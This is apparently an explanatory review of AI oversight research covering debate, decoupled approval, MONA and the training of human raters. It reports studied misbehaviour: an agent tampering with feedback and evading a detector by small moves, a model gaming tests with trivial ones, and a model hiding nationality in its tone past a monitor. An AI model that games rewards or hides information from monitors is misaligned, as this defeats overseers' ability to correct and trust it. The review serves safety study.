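Earlier experiments used people as judges more often. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story, and can show the judge quotations certified as genuine. The alternative is "consultancy", a stand-in for ordinary RLHF. In consultancy, one expert argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time under either method.

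Experiments with debate had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy. A 2023 study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 did the debating. Later work had more success when the debaters had information the judge lacked than when both had the same information.

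An early attempt to train models to debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first such improvement. More recently, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate beat consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) tested another version of debate, training models with rewards that closely followed the theory, and found that the incentives still went wrong.

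These results don't show whether debate conveys values. The two experiments with a solver and a critic used AI judges and mathematics problems with known answers, and Guan and Hou used reasoning tasks about long texts, with answers that could be checked. Accepting the right answer more often on these tasks doesn't show that a judge is better at recognising what people care about. Kenton and colleagues warn that flattering or merely plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when no objective answer exists.

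Debate seems most likely to help convey values when the obstacle is a missing fact. A debater arguing against the tags would have good reason to mention the residents' refusals. But even with all the facts, the evaluator would still have to weigh consent against broken bones, and the debaters would compete to influence that weighting. An AI judge would avoid tiring people, but it could convey only what its training and instructions already contained about their values. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of debates and audit the results instead of judging each output, so most of the information about values would have to come from those rules.

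Researchers would also have to combine many debates into one conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. If five independent arguments each triple the odds that a plan is safe, together they multiply the odds by 243. If all five rest on the same experiment, together they may only triple the odds, and a judge who hears them in five separate debates may not notice that they share a source.

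The model also took longer to reach its peak with debate than with the judge alone. This was because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

### Rating an action the system didn't take

Debate leaves the system with an incentive to influence its judge and relies on an opponent to counter that influence. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) try to remove the incentive with a method that builds on Christiano's approval-directed agents. At each step, the system chooses two actions independently, with the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks an evaluator to rate the other. Training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely.

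Suppose a system can do its work, which deserves a rating of 1, or interfere with the device that records ratings. Interfering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating recorded. The system currently interferes 20% of the time.

| Action the evaluator rates | Recorded rating if the system has just taken that action | Average recorded rating under decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 |
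| Interfering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

When the evaluator rates the action the system has just taken, interfering scores 9 points higher than working. Under decoupled approval, interfering inflates the ratings of both actions equally, so working still scores 1 point higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average change in the system's behaviour is then the same as if nobody had interfered with the ratings.

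The proof assumes that interference adds the same amount to the rating of every action. If it instead made evaluators more tolerant only of interference, interfering would get an average rating of 0.2 × 10, or 2, and working would get 1, so training would favour interfering. In this example, training would discourage interference only if the system started out interfering less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't meet their assumption.

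The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where a system collected apples. The world stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the system could push or carry. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table gives results for one family of training methods and three comparisons.

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average score from apples |
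|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the system can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary reward with approval of single actions, which gave the system no reason to seek out the blocks, though it still tampered with any it came across. Decoupling removed nearly all of the remaining difference between this system and the one that could not tamper with its reward. In a second family of methods, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

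The detector had worked well on a system that hadn't trained against it, but a system that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered undetected. Decoupled approval needed no detector, and its evaluator didn't try to spot tampering.

However, the evaluator was a program that had learned the long-term value of each action from the game's true score, and no argument could affect its judgements. The experiment shows that decoupling can protect good judgements as they are passed to the training algorithm, but not that people can make such judgements. It also adds no information about people's values.

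Decoupling also offers limited protection against explanations. An evaluator can rate a description of pushing a block without anyone pushing it, but they have to read an explanation to rate it, and by then it has already influenced them. Decoupled approval could stop a chatbot's first answer from raising the rating of an unrelated second one, but it couldn't stop the ibuprofen answer from charming the patient who is rating it.

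### Rewarding foresight instead of results

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, including much later ones. MONA credits it only with the reward at its own step. To encourage useful long-term work, that reward includes the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can take as long as they like to make the estimate, but must not base it on what the action led to.

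Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a programming task in which a model first writes tests and then writes the program. An AI rater scores the tests for correctness but is not asked whether they cover the whole problem. The program's score depends on how many of those tests it passes. The numbers below are invented, but their model faced the same choice.

| Tests the model writes | Score for tests | Score for program | Credit for the tests under ordinary training | Credit for the tests under MONA |
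|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it is easy to write a program that passes them. For example, if the program should count the items in a list, the model can test only that an empty list gives zero, then write a program that always returns zero. MONA doesn't reward the model for making its tests easy to pass, so it favours thorough tests.

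In the experiment, the model trained in the ordinary way got higher measured scores, but better tests that the researchers had held back showed that its programs were worse. Both models received the same rewards at each step, so MONA's advantage didn't come from a better-informed overseer.

MONA still works only if the overseer favours the good first step, at least slightly. Filan, who interviewed David Lindner about the work, asked why a model would avoid trivial tests if they were just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner replied that the AI rater probably gave some credit for thoroughness, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought people would also sense something odd about a set of trivial tests. If the two kinds of test had scored equally, MONA would not have steered the model towards either, and the result would have depended on the model's existing tendencies.

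In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only its summary. In the data the researchers built, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the model was about as accurate as it could be without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality had little effect on its decisions.

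The monitor had surprisingly little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency steered it towards hiding the information.

MONA's ban on using results is essential. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the model learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA therefore gives up what evaluators could learn from outcomes, which may be a lot. Another group has proposed the opposite remedy for flattery, showing evaluators a simulation of an answer's consequences before they rate it. The patient on warfarin would probably reject the ibuprofen after seeing a simulated bleed. But a system that could affect the simulation would gain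 by making its results look good, which is the kind of incentive MONA tries to remove.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but they say it can still gain within a single step by making a rater think an action will turn out well. They also allow the system to explain an action before the overseer rates it, and acknowledge that this can make such manipulation more likely. MONA would not stop an explanation that persuades a patient to approve of ibuprofen, because the persuasion needs only one step.

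MONA could help in longer exchanges. Suppose the care-home system first proposes criteria for choosing a safety measure, then recommends one. Ordinary training would reward it for proposing criteria that make its later recommendation easy to approve, such as cost and injury rates but not consent. Under MONA, the evaluator would judge the criteria on their own, before knowing what the system would recommend. An evaluator who noticed that consent was missing could mark them down.

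Filan raised an objection from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that overseers can also be wrong about the future they imagine. An overseer might approve the opening paragraph of a book a system is writing because they picture a bestseller, without noticing that the bestseller would be propaganda. Myopic training could therefore still reward the first steps of a harmful plan if the plan looked good to the overseer from the start. This danger is narrower than that of a plan nobody foresees, but explanations meant to help overseers picture the future would also let a system influence what they picture.

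MONA's language-model experiments had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. In the programming task, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it reduces performance somewhat and developers can still catch much of today's misbehaviour by monitoring.

### Teaching people how to compare

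MONA and decoupled approval both rely on people's judgements of what an action will lead to, so it matters how people reach those judgements. An algorithm that learns from people's comparisons of two clips of a system at work has to be built on an assumption about what they are comparing. One possible assumption is that they compare the total reward in each clip. Another is that they compare each clip's regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones.

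In one example, a delivery game deducts 1 point for each move and awards 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Two three-move clips start five moves from the goal. In clip A, the vehicle goes the wrong way, picks up a coin and ends eight moves from the goal. In clip B, it drives straight towards the goal and ends two moves away. Clip A totals −2 and clip B totals −3, so anyone comparing totals should slightly prefer A. But the best possible score from the start is 45. After clip A the vehicle can finish with at most 40, while after clip B it can still finish with 45, so anyone comparing decisions should strongly prefer B. An algorithm that wrongly assumed people compared totals would misread a preference for B as evidence about the value of coins or of moving.

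In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make the algorithm's assumption true by influencing how people compare clips. They taught every participant how the game awards points, then tested several ways of steering them towards one way of comparing clips or the other.

| What the researchers changed | Shift towards comparing totals | Shift towards comparing decisions |
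|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each clip | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to calculate the number | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people in one game, then tested them in another | Clear | None |
| Changed only the wording of the question | Small | Too small to be statistically significant |

Developers can't display the number in practice, because they would already need to know people's values. Teaching is possible, but people who had learned to calculate regret didn't carry the method over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it tired them out. They also note that people in the comparison group already tended to compare decisions, which left less room for a shift.

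The wording of the question needs care, because in a version of the game that included chance, a question meant to encourage one kind of comparison significantly encouraged another. The groups were also small, with nine or ten people each, except in the experiment that displayed the numbers, which had about 40.

The algorithm usually learned the true points better when people followed the assumed rule more closely. But when the researchers taught people to compare totals and tested them in the same game, the algorithm learned worse points than it did from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability, since even people who follow the assumed rule closely may not give answers that single out the right values.

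The method partly gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from their way of acting on them. Developers choose the way of acting in advance and teach people to follow it. This can make each judgement easier to interpret and therefore more informative, and it doesn't count as manipulation in the sense used here because it isn't meant to raise approval of anything. But it doesn't reduce manipulation by the system, since people taught to ask which answer shows better decision-making can still fall for a persuasive account of a bad decision. It also matters less for single answers than for long tasks, because the competing assumptions lead to mostly the same predictions for single answers.

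The participants knew exactly how much each coin was worth, but someone judging whether to tag residents has to work out their own values while following a set method, which may be harder than learning a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which raters changed their answers because they knew they were teaching an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil norms they thought it should have. Such answers may reflect what people want AI to do more than what they would do themselves, and developers would need to decide which of the two to ask for.

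### What limits human supervision

AISI researchers want to study such problems directly. Voudouris and colleagues argue that people can delegate to one another fairly safely because of social norms and institutions that don't yet constrain AI systems. They propose a research programme, drawing on the cognitive and social sciences, to strengthen human supervision and keep it reliable as AI systems do more work and move beyond people's expertise. It would address five bottlenecks:

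- biased judgement that varies with context
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and capacity to review work
- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- limited expertise for checking work

The programme is a proposal with no results of its own, but its list shows where the other remedies may run into trouble. Debate mainly addresses judges' limited expertise, and it may take more of their limited attention because there is more to read. Decoupled approval and MONA rely heavily on people's ability to reason about alternatives, since evaluators must foresee the consequences of actions that nobody has taken, or whose results they aren't allowed to use. If people are poor at this, both methods will train systems on poor forecasts.

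Researchers could test this before using either method on value-laden tasks. They would show experienced care-home staff proposed safety measures, ask which ones they expected to approve of a year after adoption, and follow up at homes that had adopted them. Large, consistent errors would mean developers needed to improve staff's foresight, or show them real results and accept some of the risk that MONA avoids.

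None of the training methods addresses contested values. If 60% of relatives favour tags after a fair debate and 40% oppose them, more reliable judges might confirm that split, but they wouldn't settle whether the majority may decide for residents who said no.
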